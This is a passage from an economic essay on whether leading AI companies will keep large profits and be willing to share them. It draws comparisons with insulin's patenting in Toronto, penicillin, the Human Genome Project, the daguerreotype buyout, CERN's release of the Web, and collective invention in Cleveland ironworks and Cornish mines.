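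Graylin also compares AI developers to Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet. Cisco's shares lost more than 86% of their value after March 2000 and did not return to their peak until December 2025. This is a good warning to investors but weaker evidence about the captured share, because Cisco's sales kept growing and its profits recovered. Its shareholders lost money mainly because they had paid too much for the shares.

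### Why a few companies might still dominate

The opposing view is that size is such an advantage in AI that only one or a few companies will remain dominant. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that scale, data and the generality of AI systems could make the industry a "natural global oligopoly", but added that economists were far from agreeing on this.

Customers may also stay after a rival has caught up. PitchBook reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has 54% of the market among large companies, which have built it into their testing and compliance systems. Replacing it takes work, so profits could last longer than a lead in test scores. Graylin sees no loyalty among these customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine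 times as much as a year earlier. This is the best available figure, but it doesn't settle the question, because customers who want more AI might be just as willing to buy it from a cheaper supplier.

Computing power is probably the strongest barrier to newcomers. About half of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments falls in the period to 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under contracts without a fixed price. Only about $213.8 billion of the total is cancellable or subject to conditions not yet met. Few companies other than OpenAI could raise such sums. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in November 2025 of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though the company has since revised its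 plans.

These contracts could also make competition fiercer. Some require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. A company with such a contract gains from selling spare capacity at almost any price, as an airline does with its last empty seats. If several developers have ordered too much capacity, they may cut prices until they lose the profits that their size was supposed to protect.

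So far, expenses have used up most of the income. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company, quoted by Rijo, attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The research firm Sacra calculates that the ratio of revenue to computing and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Anthropic can afford this for some time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company kept about $117 billion from its share sales in November, against $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year.

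OpenAI is losing far more. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its operating loss for the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). This figure includes pay in shares, which probably explains why it is higher than the $10.9 billion OpenAI had reported to investors. OpenAI also expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027.

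Both companies are losing money despite being months ahead of every open model, so that lead is not yet enough to make a company very profitable. AI profits could still become large, because both companies are paying now for capacity they expect to use later.

### What a string of leads does to the formula

The calculation above treats a model as a single invention, but a developer that loses its lead every few months may regain it each time with a new model. The rate d then becomes the yearly risk that the company falls behind for good, instead of the rate at which any one model ages. With a starting share of 50%, a risk of about 10% a year gives a lifetime share of 17%, and a risk of 2% gives 36%. If the company never falls behind for good, d is zero and it keeps the full 50%.

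However, a company with close followers is unlikely to start with 50%. Customers can use an open model from a few months ago for little more than the cost of running it, so the leader can charge only for what its newest model adds. If the value of the best available AI doubles every year and open models lag by 93 days, the open model provides 84% of the value and the leader can charge only for the other 16%. If it keeps half of that, its captured share is 8%. If the value of AI grows by only 10% a year, the same lag and split give the leader 1.2%.

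So a string of leads is valuable only while progress is fast. A company that captured 8% of AI's value to society would reach the windfall marker of $1.18 trillion once that value was about $15 trillion a year. If it captured 1.2%, AI would have to be worth about $98 trillion a year, more than four-fifths of the world's present output. Both figures leave out the cost of developing the next model, so AI would actually have to be worth more.

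The leader could do much better if AI began to improve itself. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer whose unreleased models did most of its research might progress faster than anyone who had to wait for the public version. Rivals' lag would then grow with each generation instead of resetting. Raschka's measurements can't rule this out because they cover only released models.

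### What the captured share means for prediction

On the evidence up to December 2026, the leading AI developers' dominance looks more likely to erode than to last. Open models are only months behind the best ones, and the two best-known developers both made operating losses in the third quarter. The main reason for doubt is self-improving AI, because past competition is a poor guide to its effects.

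If profits do erode, AI companies will have little to give up compared with the value they create. Most of the benefit will reach the public anyway, as it did with nearly all earlier inventions, so a decision to give up the rest will matter less than it seems. The sums could still be enormous. Graylin puts the world's white-collar wages at about $30 trillion a year. If AI created that much value each year and its developers captured Nordhaus's 2.2%, together they would earn $660 billion a year, a little over half of the windfall marker.

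Investors seem to expect something between a collapse and a windfall. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December, according to Dina. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay that much for a constant profit of $112 billion a year, or roughly that much for a one-in-ten chance of a permanent windfall and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing.

If one company kept a third or a half of the value of AGI, far more would be at stake than in anything in the historical record. Franklin, the Curies and the polio researchers each gave up a small part of the value of one product, and some of them had only a doubtful claim to that. Their choices are most relevant if AI companies have relatively little to give away. They are much weaker evidence about how the owners of a lasting monopoly would behave, and that is where a refusal to share would do the most harm.

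## Who owned the invention and who paid for it

Jonas Salk probably could not have owned the polio vaccine, because the charity that paid for his research would not have allowed it. Tim Berners-Lee needed CERN's agreement to release the Web's software. Such cases suggest that institutions explain why inventors gave up private gains better than character does. On this view, scientists give up patents because a university or a charity supports them and their colleagues disapprove of profiting from discoveries, and the same people would behave differently in a company with investors. If that is right, the inventors' generosity is a poor guide to how AI founders will behave, because the founders' circumstances are nearly the opposite.

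This claim can't be tested on inventors who had no choice. Insulin is a better test because its discoverers could have kept their rights, and a scientist they consulted hoped they would take a share of the income.

### Insulin in Toronto

In 1921 John Macleod, a professor of physiology at the University of Toronto, gave the surgeon Frederick Banting a small laboratory, some dogs and a student assistant, Charles Best. Banting wanted to isolate insulin, the substance in the pancreas that controls blood sugar. James Collip, a biochemist visiting from Alberta, joined them in December and purified their extract, and in January 1922 it saved the life of a fourteen-year-old diabetic. Public and charitable money paid for the work. According to a history by the University of Toronto, the university's Connaught Laboratories, which made vaccines without profit, contributed $5,000 from its reserves,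 a New York donor gave $10,000, and the province of Ontario later paid $25,000 towards a $43,000 insulin factory.

Collip could still have taken his purification method home to Alberta, and he suggested that he might patent it. Connaught's director, John FitzGerald, responded with an agreement in which the researchers promised not to take out a patent with a drug company during their first period of work with Connaught.

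By April 1922 the researchers had decided they needed to patent insulin before an outsider did. In a letter to the university's president, quoted in the Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, they proposed to publish the method and hold a defensive patent, so that "no one could secure a profitable monopoly." They wanted the patent to name only Best and Collip, who were not physicians, because the medical profession's code forbade doctors to profit from a remedy.

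They knew of more profitable arrangements. Jokichi Takamine, an industrial chemist, had patented adrenaline in 1900 and licensed it exclusively to the drug company Parke-Davis. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) describes another arrangement, which Macleod learned about from Edward Kendall, the discoverer of the thyroid hormone thyroxine. Kendall had transferred his patent to the University of Minnesota, which could pay him up to 10% of its income from the drug. He had not asked for a share, but he saw no reason why the discoverer of a hormone should earn less than the inventor of "a new wireless telephone", and he hoped Toronto would adopt the same system. Toronto copied much of Kendall's licence but left out the inventor's share.

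Banting at first refused to be named on any patent, but he gave in because an American patent that left out a main inventor might be invalid. Beran, Gale and Yudkin (2022), in *The insulin market reaches 100*, write that he kept his name off the Canadian patent, and quote him as saying "insulin belongs to the world, not to me". But *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* lists him as an inventor on both the Canadian and the American patents of 1923. The sale is well documented. In January 1923, Banting, Best and Collip (1923) transferred their rights for a dollar each in *Assignment to the Governors of the University of Toronto*.

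Insulin passes the four tests much better than Salk's vaccine does. The American patent office rejected a first application because a German researcher, Georg Zülzer, had patented a pancreatic extract in 1912, but it accepted a later one that stressed the new extract's safety in continuous use. The inventors knew that insulin was valuable, because the drug company Eli Lilly had been offering its help since December 1921. The doctors' code did not bind Best or Collip. The university seems to have had no prior claim, because the researchers offered it the patent and asked it to take charge. Royalties went to a research fund and to the institutions where the inventors worked. The Canadian parliament also voted Banting an annuity, but as an honour, not as payment for the patent.

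How much they gave up depends on whose terms we use for comparison. Under Kendall's terms, they would have received a tenth of Toronto's 5% royalty, or half a percent of sales. They might have become rich under terms like Takamine's.

### What Toronto did with the patents

Connaught could not make enough insulin, so in May 1922 the university gave Eli Lilly a one-year exclusive licence for the United States and Central and South America. George Walden, a chemist at Lilly, discovered that insulin separates from the extract at a particular acidity. His discovery raised the yield between 10 and 100 times, according to Beran and colleagues, and made insulin commercially viable.

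In September Lilly applied for an American patent on Walden's process and on the purer product, without telling Toronto. The licence required Lilly to hand over such patents in other countries but, through an oversight, not in the United States. The university's patent adviser, Charles Riches, warned that Lilly's claims could give it a monopoly on insulin in the United States, however the insulin was made.

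Toronto supported a rival application from Philip Shaffer of Washington University in St. Louis, who had made much the same discovery. Lilly then assigned Walden's patent to Toronto. It also proposed that every future licensee assign its patents to Toronto, so that no competitor could shut Lilly out of the market with a better process. In April 1923 the university made joining this patent pool a condition of its licences. It refused to extend Lilly's exclusive licence into 1924.

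Lilly's decision to hand over Walden's patent is the closest any company in this story came to giving up a windfall, though generosity played little part. Cassier and Sinding think Lilly wanted to keep working with the university and avoid a legal fight with the admired discoverers of insulin. Lilly also kept a lasting lead in know-how. Toronto could press Lilly because the university had applied for the basic patent first.

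The licences also let the university act as a drug regulator when governments barely regulated drugs. It examined each applicant's staff and factory, tested batches, approved advertisements and could refer a disputed price to three auditors. It turned away several firms it considered unqualified.

The University of Toronto's 5% royalty was more controversial. The Medical Research Council (MRC), a British government body that had accepted the British rights from Toronto, argued in 1924 that control over quality was the only good reason to patent a remedy. It said royalties made patients pay for research. Toronto replied that it tested North American firms' insulin for free, while British firms had to pay for their tests. Although the inventors had given up their income, the university kept some for its own purposes.

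One of the licences went to Denmark. August Krogh, a Danish physiologist whose wife Marie had diabetes, visited Macleod in late 1922 and got permission to make insulin in Scandinavia, as *The Nobel Prize of Physiology or Medicine, 1923* recounts. He founded Nordisk with the physician Hans Christian Hagedorn. According to *100 Years since the Discovery of Insulin*, two former Nordisk employees, Harald and Thorvald Pedersen, started a competitor called Novo in 1925 after a heated argument with Hagedorn, and the two companies merged in 1989 to form Novo Nordisk.

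### Insulin prices after the transfer

In the 1930s Lilly was selling insulin for 3.5% of its original price. Better production methods explain part of the fall, but competition among licensees and Toronto's power to challenge prices probably helped. In 1941, however, American prosecutors charged Lilly and two other licensees with fixing prices. By 1942 the basic patents had expired, and Lilly stopped sending its samples to Toronto.

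Novo Nordisk, Lilly and Sanofi now dominate the insulin market, which is known for high prices. Manufacturers have made human insulin in genetically modified microbes since the 1980s, and they later developed altered versions, called analogues, that they could patent. Lilly's analogue Humalog cost $21 a vial in the United States in 1999 and more than $320 in 2019. Ordinary human insulin costs an estimated $2.28–3.37 a vial to make. *Patents and regulatory exclusivities on FDA-approved insulin products* reports that roughly one in six American patients rations insulin because of the cost. Beran and colleagues blame intermediaries as well as manufacturers, and note that Walmart was selling human insulin for $25 a vial. Lilly cut Humalog's list price by 70% in 2023.

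The discoverers could not have prevented this. The rights they gave away covered their own extract and lasted less than twenty years, and they had no claim to molecules that other people designed sixty years later. An AI company that published one model would likewise have no claim to the models that others developed within months.

### Penicillin without a patent

Scientists at Oxford made the opposite choice with penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in a mould in 1928, and Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues turned it into a usable drug in 1940 and 1941. *The Discovery of Penicillin* describes how Chain and Florey disagreed about patenting it. Chain, who had trained in Germany, where academic chemists often worked with industry, believed a patent was essential, but Florey thought it unethical to patent such a drug. By most accounts, Florey consulted Henry Dale, who had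 inspected Toronto's insulin patents for the MRC in 1922, and Dale advised against applying. Chain then tried the MRC's secretary, Edward Mellanby, who also objected. Oxford sought no patent on the product or the process, at home or abroad, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021).

Florey and Chain had the same employer and funding, so institutional differences cannot explain why they disagreed about patenting penicillin. Florey's opposition prevailed partly because Chain could not easily seek a patent without the support of Florey, his professor, or the MRC.

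The American company Merck and Andrew Moyer, a scientist at an American government laboratory, patented methods of producing penicillin. After the war, British manufacturers had to pay royalties on a drug discovered in Britain, and many people there complained that the Americans had stolen it, a claim historians have since called a myth.

An Oxford patent might not have helped much. British practice allowed patents on processes but not on chemicals, and the Americans had developed far more productive processes. *Alexander Fleming* describes how over twenty companies freely exchanged technical information in a wartime programme organised by the American government. A Dutch company used its own mould and methods, avoided the patent disputes, and helped bring down the price. Still, Oxford had no patent to bargain with, whereas Toronto had been able to make Lilly share an improvement.

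### The genome release rule

The Human Genome Project was a mainly public effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Its leaders met in Bermuda in February 1996 and agreed that laboratories would automatically put new stretches of sequence longer than 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. The main American and British funders then made rapid release a condition of their grants. Daily publication left laboratories almost no time to prepare patent applications, so their scientists gave up most of their possible claims when they accepted the grants.

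In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a manufacturer of laboratory equipment founded Celera, a company that planned to sequence the genome faster than the public laboratories, sell access to its database and patent a few hundred genes, though it filed preliminary applications on about 6,500 genes. Celera could use everything the public laboratories released, but they could not use its data. When it published its sequence in 2001, it limited how much academics could download and charged companies for access. But the free public data improved quickly, and in 2005 Celera gave its sequence to the public database.

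The economist Heidi Williams estimated in 2013 that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20–30%, even though the public project had also sequenced those genes within about two years.

Public funding gave officials the power to require openness, but they did not always use it. Venter had previously worked at the US National Institutes of Health, a public agency, which in 1991 began applying for patents on thousands of gene fragments from his laboratory. A new director abandoned the applications in 1994.

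### France buys the daguerreotype

An inventor can also give up exclusivity for a price. Louis Daguerre, who invented the first practical form of photography, offered his instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to subscribers for 1,000 francs each. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) reports that Daguerre found no buyer. In June 1839 the French interior minister, Duchatel, asked parliament to acquire the process for the public. His *Bill Presented to the Chamber of Deputies, France* conceded that no patent could protect the process, because anybody who learned it could use it. France therefore seems to have bought a trade secret, although Kremer calls it a patent.

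Daguerre received a pension of 6,000 francs a year, and the son of his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce, received 4,000. Half of each pension would pass to the recipient's widow. Daguerre had first asked for 200,000 francs, although the English text of the bill gives 2,000,000, which may be a misprint. At 5% interest, 200,000 francs would yield 10,000 a year for ever, so pensions that ended with the recipients and their widows were worth somewhat less. Daguerre also kept a patent in England. He fails the fourth test, but photographers outside England could use and improve the process for free, and it spread within months.

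Kremer developed this case into a general proposal. A patent holder charges high prices that exclude some buyers, yet earns less than the invention is worth to society. A government could solve both problems by buying the patent and letting everyone use it, if it knew what to pay. Kremer proposed finding the price in four steps.

1. Companies bid for the patent in an auction, which gives an estimate of its private value.
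2. The government offers the owner that value multiplied by a fixed markup, to reflect the benefit to everyone else. The owner may refuse.
3. The government puts most of the patents it buys into the public domain.
4. It sells a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidder, so that companies have a reason to bid seriously.

The research Kremer reviews suggests that an original invention is worth more than three times as much to society as to its owner, but he generally assumes a ratio of two to be cautious. With a markup of two, the owner of a patent valued at $100 million would receive $200 million.

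The main weakness is that an owner could bribe companies to bid too much. Governments might also cheat inventors. In 1802, South Carolina agreed to buy the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid, and had Whitney arrested. The legislature reversed this in 1804.

| Case | Who paid for the work | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
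| Insulin | University, province and donors | The inventors, then the university | Patents with open licences and a 5% royalty |
| Penicillin | Mainly charitable and public funds | Senior scientists at Oxford and their advisers | No Oxford patent; others patented processes |
| Public genome project | Governments and a charity | The funders | Release within about a day |
| Celera's genome | Shareholders | The company | Restricted access until 2005 |
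| Daguerreotype | Daguerre and his partner | Daguerre and the French state | Sold for pensions |

Public and charitable funding is correlated with openness in this table, but these are a few famous cases rather than a random sample. Benjamin Franklin is an exception, because he had no public funding for his stove and still refused a patent. He also had no investors, so he gave up only his own money.

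### What scientists want

Scientists may also care less about money than other people do. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described common ownership of discoveries as a basic norm of science. A scientist who publishes a finding gives up control of it and gets credit for being first. The National Academies' *Intellectual-Property Issues in Biological Research* reports that patents deeply trouble many researchers, who believe that science advances fastest when everyone can use earlier results. Fleming followed the norm when he gave his mould to other scientists, including those who passed it to Oxford.

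Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated how much pay scientists will give up to take part in open science. He compared different offers to the same person, because the ablest scientists often get both higher pay and more freedom, which makes comparisons between scientists misleading. His sample was 164 job offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral posts (Williams 2015, *Scientific workforce*). Employers that let them take part in open science offered about 20% less. This discount did not appear when Stern compared offers across different people.

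It isn't clear that the biologists were making a sacrifice. Publications help scientists get better jobs later, so some of them may have been investing in their careers. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about the pay they would want in jobs with and without the chance to publish. The answers varied widely, and some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. More able scientists wanted a larger premium to give up publishing.

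These studies suggest that the effects of institutions and character are hard to separate, because people choose where to work. Someone who values openness is more likely to accept a university salary, and the university then makes openness easier. So some of the openness that seems to come from public funding probably comes from who applied for the job. This is some reason to treat the AI founders' choices of company structure as evidence of their intentions. But a fifth of a biologist's salary is far too small a sum to show what anyone would do with billions.

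### AI companies and other people's money

The investors who paid for most of the development of the leading AI models expect a return, unlike the donors to the polio charity, who expected only a vaccine.

Employees' shares add to the pressure for profit. An AI researcher who persuades an employer to publish its best model may lose most of their savings, while a professor who argues for publishing a method risks little. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. They had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman more than the board, so nobody can tell how much the money mattered.

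The law restricts what directors can give away. Directors of an ordinary company registered in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must serve the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely object to donations or low prices that directors can connect to long-term profit, but directors who openly reject profit as a goal are in a weaker position. Craigslist's controlling shareholders wanted to keep most of the website's classified advertisements free as a community service, and they adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority shareholder. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down the defence, ruling that the directors of a for-profit company could not adopt a policy of not maximising its value to shareholders.

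The sale of a company can leave directors with even less freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so far above the company's apparent value that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run Twitter.

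Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Their directors have more freedom than directors of ordinary companies to give up profit, because they must balance it against other people's interests and a stated public benefit. They meet this duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and decide in a way that some person of sound judgment could approve. They could therefore lower prices or donate shares at some cost to investors.

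The law doesn't set a minimum weight that directors of a public benefit corporation must give to the public benefit, and members of the public cannot sue if directors neglect it. Only shareholders can sue, and they are also the ones who would pay for the public benefit. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. The board and a majority of the voting shares can give up the company's status as a public benefit corporation, unless the charter makes this harder.

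A very large gift would be legally risky even for a public benefit corporation. Directors who published the models whose revenue was supposed to pay for Anthropic's computing contracts would struggle to argue that they had balanced shareholders' interests with the public's. The law is also untested on this scale. Ortutay notes that the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller. Anthropic's promise to put at least 5% of its stock into its Public Benefit Fund is safer because the company made it before the public sale, so the new shareholders knew about it when they decided what to pay.

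Directors could accept a buyout of the kind Kremer proposed without being generous, but with a markup of two, a government would have to pay about $2.8 trillion for Anthropic at its recent share price. That is roughly half of what the US federal government collects in a year, and the models the government bought would soon be out of date.

Unlike the company, the founders can give away their own shares without asking investors, much as Franklin could refuse his patent. The institutional explanation therefore predicts little about their personal gifts, but it gives fairly strong reasons to doubt that a company would voluntarily give up most of a windfall.

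### Did the public pay for AI too?

One reply is that AI companies owe much of their success to public money and shared work. Governments supported research on neural networks, the type of system behind today's models, for decades when few companies were interested. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. They trained it on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that other academics had assembled. They published the method, but unlike Banting they formed a company and sold it to Google at auction for $44 million. By then universities widely encouraged their researchers to start companies, so Toronto no longer pushed its scientists to give up private gains as it had in Banting's time.

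Language models also depend on text by millions of people, including the volunteers who wrote Wikipedia. Few of these people have a legal claim to the profits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge in that case had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no payment.

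Taxpayers and writers contributed to AI, which is a good argument that the companies owe the public something but a poor reason to expect them to pay voluntarily. The polio charity and the genome project's funders set their terms before the scientists began, and the University of Toronto had a patent to bargain with. AI's contributors mostly attached no conditions, so they can now get a share only through taxes, new laws or goodwill. Governments could still attach conditions to what AI companies want from them next, such as public contracts or access to health records.

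## Rivals, adoption and the business case for openness

A company that opens its technology to everyone may earn more, because free access attracts users who then buy something else from it. In that case it has given up an exclusive right but no income, so its decision is poor evidence of generosity. Several famous gifts to the public, including Tesla's patents and many AI models, seem to have been at least partly commercial decisions of this kind.

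### When openness pays

A firm gains by opening a technology when wider adoption and other people's improvements are worth more to it than the exclusivity it loses. Suppose a firm with an exclusive technology has 30% of a market worth 100, so it earns 30. If it opens the technology, competitors take most of the business and its share falls to 6%. But if cheap access and outside improvements expand the market to 600, it earns 36.

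If the firm opens the technology, it breaks even at a 5% share. At 4% it would earn 24, which is 6 less than the 30 it would earn by keeping the technology closed. The size of the sacrifice depends on what the firm expected when it decided. A firm that opened its technology hoping to earn 36 and earned only 18 made a bad bet rather than a gift.

The rule also assumes the firm has something left to sell. A carmaker that opens a patent still sells cars, but an inventor with no product would get none of the larger market. Openness is therefore more likely to be a real sacrifice for individuals than for companies.

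### The Web and Gopher

In the early 1990s it was hard to find things on the internet. A small team at the University of Minnesota released one solution, Gopher, in 1991. It presented documents in menus, like the sections of a library. Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web, developed at CERN, instead let authors put links inside documents. Gopher was much more popular at first. In March 1992 Berners-Lee suggested combining the two systems, but Gopher's lead developer, Mark McCahill, looked at the Web and declined, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016).

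The licence from the University of Minnesota (1993) let anyone use and modify Gopher for non-commercial purposes, but commercial use required permission. In early 1993 the university announced that businesses would have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars, depending on their size. It had reasons to charge, since six people were maintaining software for the whole internet with no extra funding while also answering the university's computer help line. But many users had contributed code to Gopher and felt betrayed. McCahill (1993), in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*, pointed out that only commercial sites running the university's own server program needed a licence, and that other versions were free, but by then the rumour of a general fee had been circulating for months.

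Berners-Lee wanted to remove any such doubt about the Web. In his memoir, *Weaving the Web*, he recalls considering a licence that would have required people who distributed modified versions to share their code too. He dropped the idea after hearing that large companies would avoid software with any conditions attached. On April 30, 1993, two CERN officials, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed a statement that put the Web's basic browser, its server and a library of shared code into the public domain. CERN gave up "all intellectual property rights to this code" (quoted in Smith and Flückiger, *Licensing the Web*) and allowed anyone to use, copy, change and distribute it.

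CERN's stated aim in opening the Web was to promote compatibility and common standards in computing. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to the laboratory's founding convention of 1953, which required it to publish its results or make them generally available. The article suggests that CERN would do the same again, even knowing what the Web would become, but nobody can test this and CERN is not a neutral judge of it.

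#### What CERN gave up

CERN had less to give up in 1993 than people often assume. Berners-Lee had announced the Web publicly in August 1991, more than a year earlier, so it was too late to apply for a patent. CERN still had copyright in its own programs, but competitors could write their own. A fee might have brought in some money from companies in a hurry, but it would also have given them a reason to choose another system.

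The public-domain release still allowed a company to modify the code and claim exclusive rights in its own version. In November 1994 CERN therefore released the next version of the server under a licence. It kept the copyright but granted everyone a permanent right to use and change the software for free, as long as they credited CERN. Smith and Flückiger write that CERN later realised this licence also let others keep their improvements to themselves.

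Openness seems to have been one of several reasons the Web overtook Gopher. One of Gopher's programmers told MinnPost that the fee "socially killed Gopher", and Hoogland, quoted by CERN, calls the release the source of the Web's success. Lee, in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, agrees that the fee drove developers away but considers it one cause among several. Mosaic, a browser from the University of Illinois, displayed pictures within the text and could open Gopher documents as well as Web pages. Its developers worked at a well-known supercomputing centre, which brought it publicity. The Gopher team, meanwhile, tried to make most of the improvements itself.

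The traffic figures fit Lee's view better. In January 1993 the Web accounted for 0.002% of traffic on the main American research network and ranked 127th among its sources. By September, about six months after the fee announcement, it had climbed to 16th, but Gopher was still 10th. The Web didn't pull far ahead until about mid-1994, when Mosaic was spreading quickly. The fee probably hurt Gopher most by discouraging people who might have built a program like Mosaic for it.

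#### What Berners-Lee gave up

Berners-Lee's own choice more plausibly counts as a sacrifice. In 1992 he and his colleague Robert Cailliau asked a lawyer about starting a company called Websoft, according to Time's *Tim Berners-Lee*. They decided against it because it was risky and Berners-Lee expected competitors to create incompatible browsers that would divide the Web. Cailliau told the magazine that Berners-Lee was "not after the money".

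Netscape gives an idea of what such a company might have been worth. Marc Andreessen, who had co-written Mosaic as a student, founded it with the businessman Jim Clark in 1994. When it went public in August 1995, the market valued it at almost $3 billion and Andreessen's stake at more than $50 million. Berners-Lee could perhaps have made a similar fortune, though Websoft might also have failed. But he could not have taken a share of everything people now do on the Web. Netscape depended on a free standard, and its profits from browsers disappeared once Microsoft gave its own browser away.

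Berners-Lee also thought a Web he owned would have stayed small. In an email, Berners-Lee (2009) wrote that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) might have encouraged him to form a start-up, and that the world might then have waited 17 years for the Web, as it had for RSA, an encryption method MIT had patented. He was sure several competing systems would have appeared instead of one. Red Hat's *Standards and Control* quotes a similar remark he made in 1998, that nobody can propose a universal space and keep control of it.

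If he was right, the rule explains why he wanted the Web to be open, but not why he was willing to earn so little from it. He had no product to sell in the larger market. He gave up a chance at tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars for something he wanted more. This was a real sacrifice, though a much smaller one than the Web's present value suggests.

#### Royalty-free standards

In 1994 Berners-Lee left CERN and founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where companies and universities agree on technical standards. Its members included Microsoft, Apple and IBM, which all held many patents. If a standard required a patented method, the patent's owner could have charged everyone who used the Web.

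In May 2003 the consortium adopted a policy to prevent this. Everyone who helps develop a standard must grant free licenses to any patent essential to it. A participant may exclude a particular patent, but only by naming it soon after the first public draft. If an essential patent is still unavailable on these terms, a special group looks for a way around it. A standard that requires a fee needs nearly unanimous support. The policy does not affect members' other patents.

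In W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Approves Patent Policy* (2003), Berners-Lee said that members had made a "business decision" that they and everyone else would benefit most from royalty-free standards. Each company gave up fees on a few patents and was protected against everyone else's in a fast-growing market.

### Sharing among competitors

Companies have also shared improvements with direct rivals. The economic historian Robert Allen called this collective invention in a 1983 study of ironmakers in Cleveland, in the north-east of England. Between about 1850 and 1875, firms there openly reported the designs and performance of their blast furnaces. Engineers had no theory for working out how tall a furnace should be or how hot the air blown into it should be, and building one to find out was expensive. When one firm built a slightly taller furnace and used less fuel, others copied it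 and built theirs a little taller still. Furnaces grew from about 50 feet to more than 80.

Tin and copper miners in Cornwall did something similar with steam engines, after an unhappy experience with a patent. Their mines flooded, and the coal for the pumps had to come by sea from Wales. James Watt's 1769 patent covered an engine that used far less coal than the older type. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mines a third of what they saved on coal. If Watt's engine cut a mine's coal bill from £3,000 a year to £1,000, the mine would owe them about £667 a year.

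*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how mine owners came to resent these payments. Several Cornish engineers had ideas for better engines, but Boulton and Watt refused to license the patent to them. Some mines installed pirate engines, and Boulton and Watt sued and won in 1799. The patent expired the next year, after which they received no more orders from Cornish mines.

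In 1811 a group of mine managers began a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design and fuel efficiency of each engine. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall without patenting it, and other engineers copied it. Engineers measured efficiency as the pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. Watt's engines had reached about 26 million, but by 1844 the Cornish average was above 50 million and the best engines exceeded 100 million. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents from 1750 to 1852, and six of those 14 came after the *Reporter* began.

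Nuvolari explains the sharing mainly by self-interest. Investors typically owned shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked for many mines, and a good result in the *Reporter* was free advertising.

The contrast with Watt is less clear than it seems. *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (Selgin and Turner, 2011) attributes the slow arrival of high-pressure steam to causes other than Watt's patent, including a common belief that it was too dangerous. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* uses new archival evidence to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. Cornish engines hardly improved in the decade after the patent expired. Its expiry made sharing possible, but the managers still had to organise it.

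#### Why sharing sometimes stops

Bessen and Nuvolari's *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* offers a more general explanation. A new technology often competes with an older one for decades, because a shortage of skilled workers or suitable sites keeps the new producers from supplying the whole market. Until they can, the older technology largely determines the price.

Suppose the old method costs $10 per unit and the new one $6, and one firm using the new method cuts its cost to $5. While old producers keep the price at $10, this firm earns $5 per unit whether or not it shares the improvement with a rival, and if it shares, it may learn something in return. But once the old method has disappeared, competition pushes the price down to $6. The firm then earns $1 per unit if it keeps the improvement secret and nothing if it shares it.

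American cotton weaving followed this pattern. The Boston Manufacturing Company patented a power loom in 1815 and charged $15 for a licence to build one. But a loom in the company's own mill earned more than $200 a year, because cloth prices still reflected the cost of hand weaving and of British imports, which were taxed. The company stopped patenting its main inventions after 1821, and its competitors quickly adopted them. By 1833 power looms had replaced hand weaving of coarse cloth. Inventors patented all the important improvements of the 1840s and 1850s.

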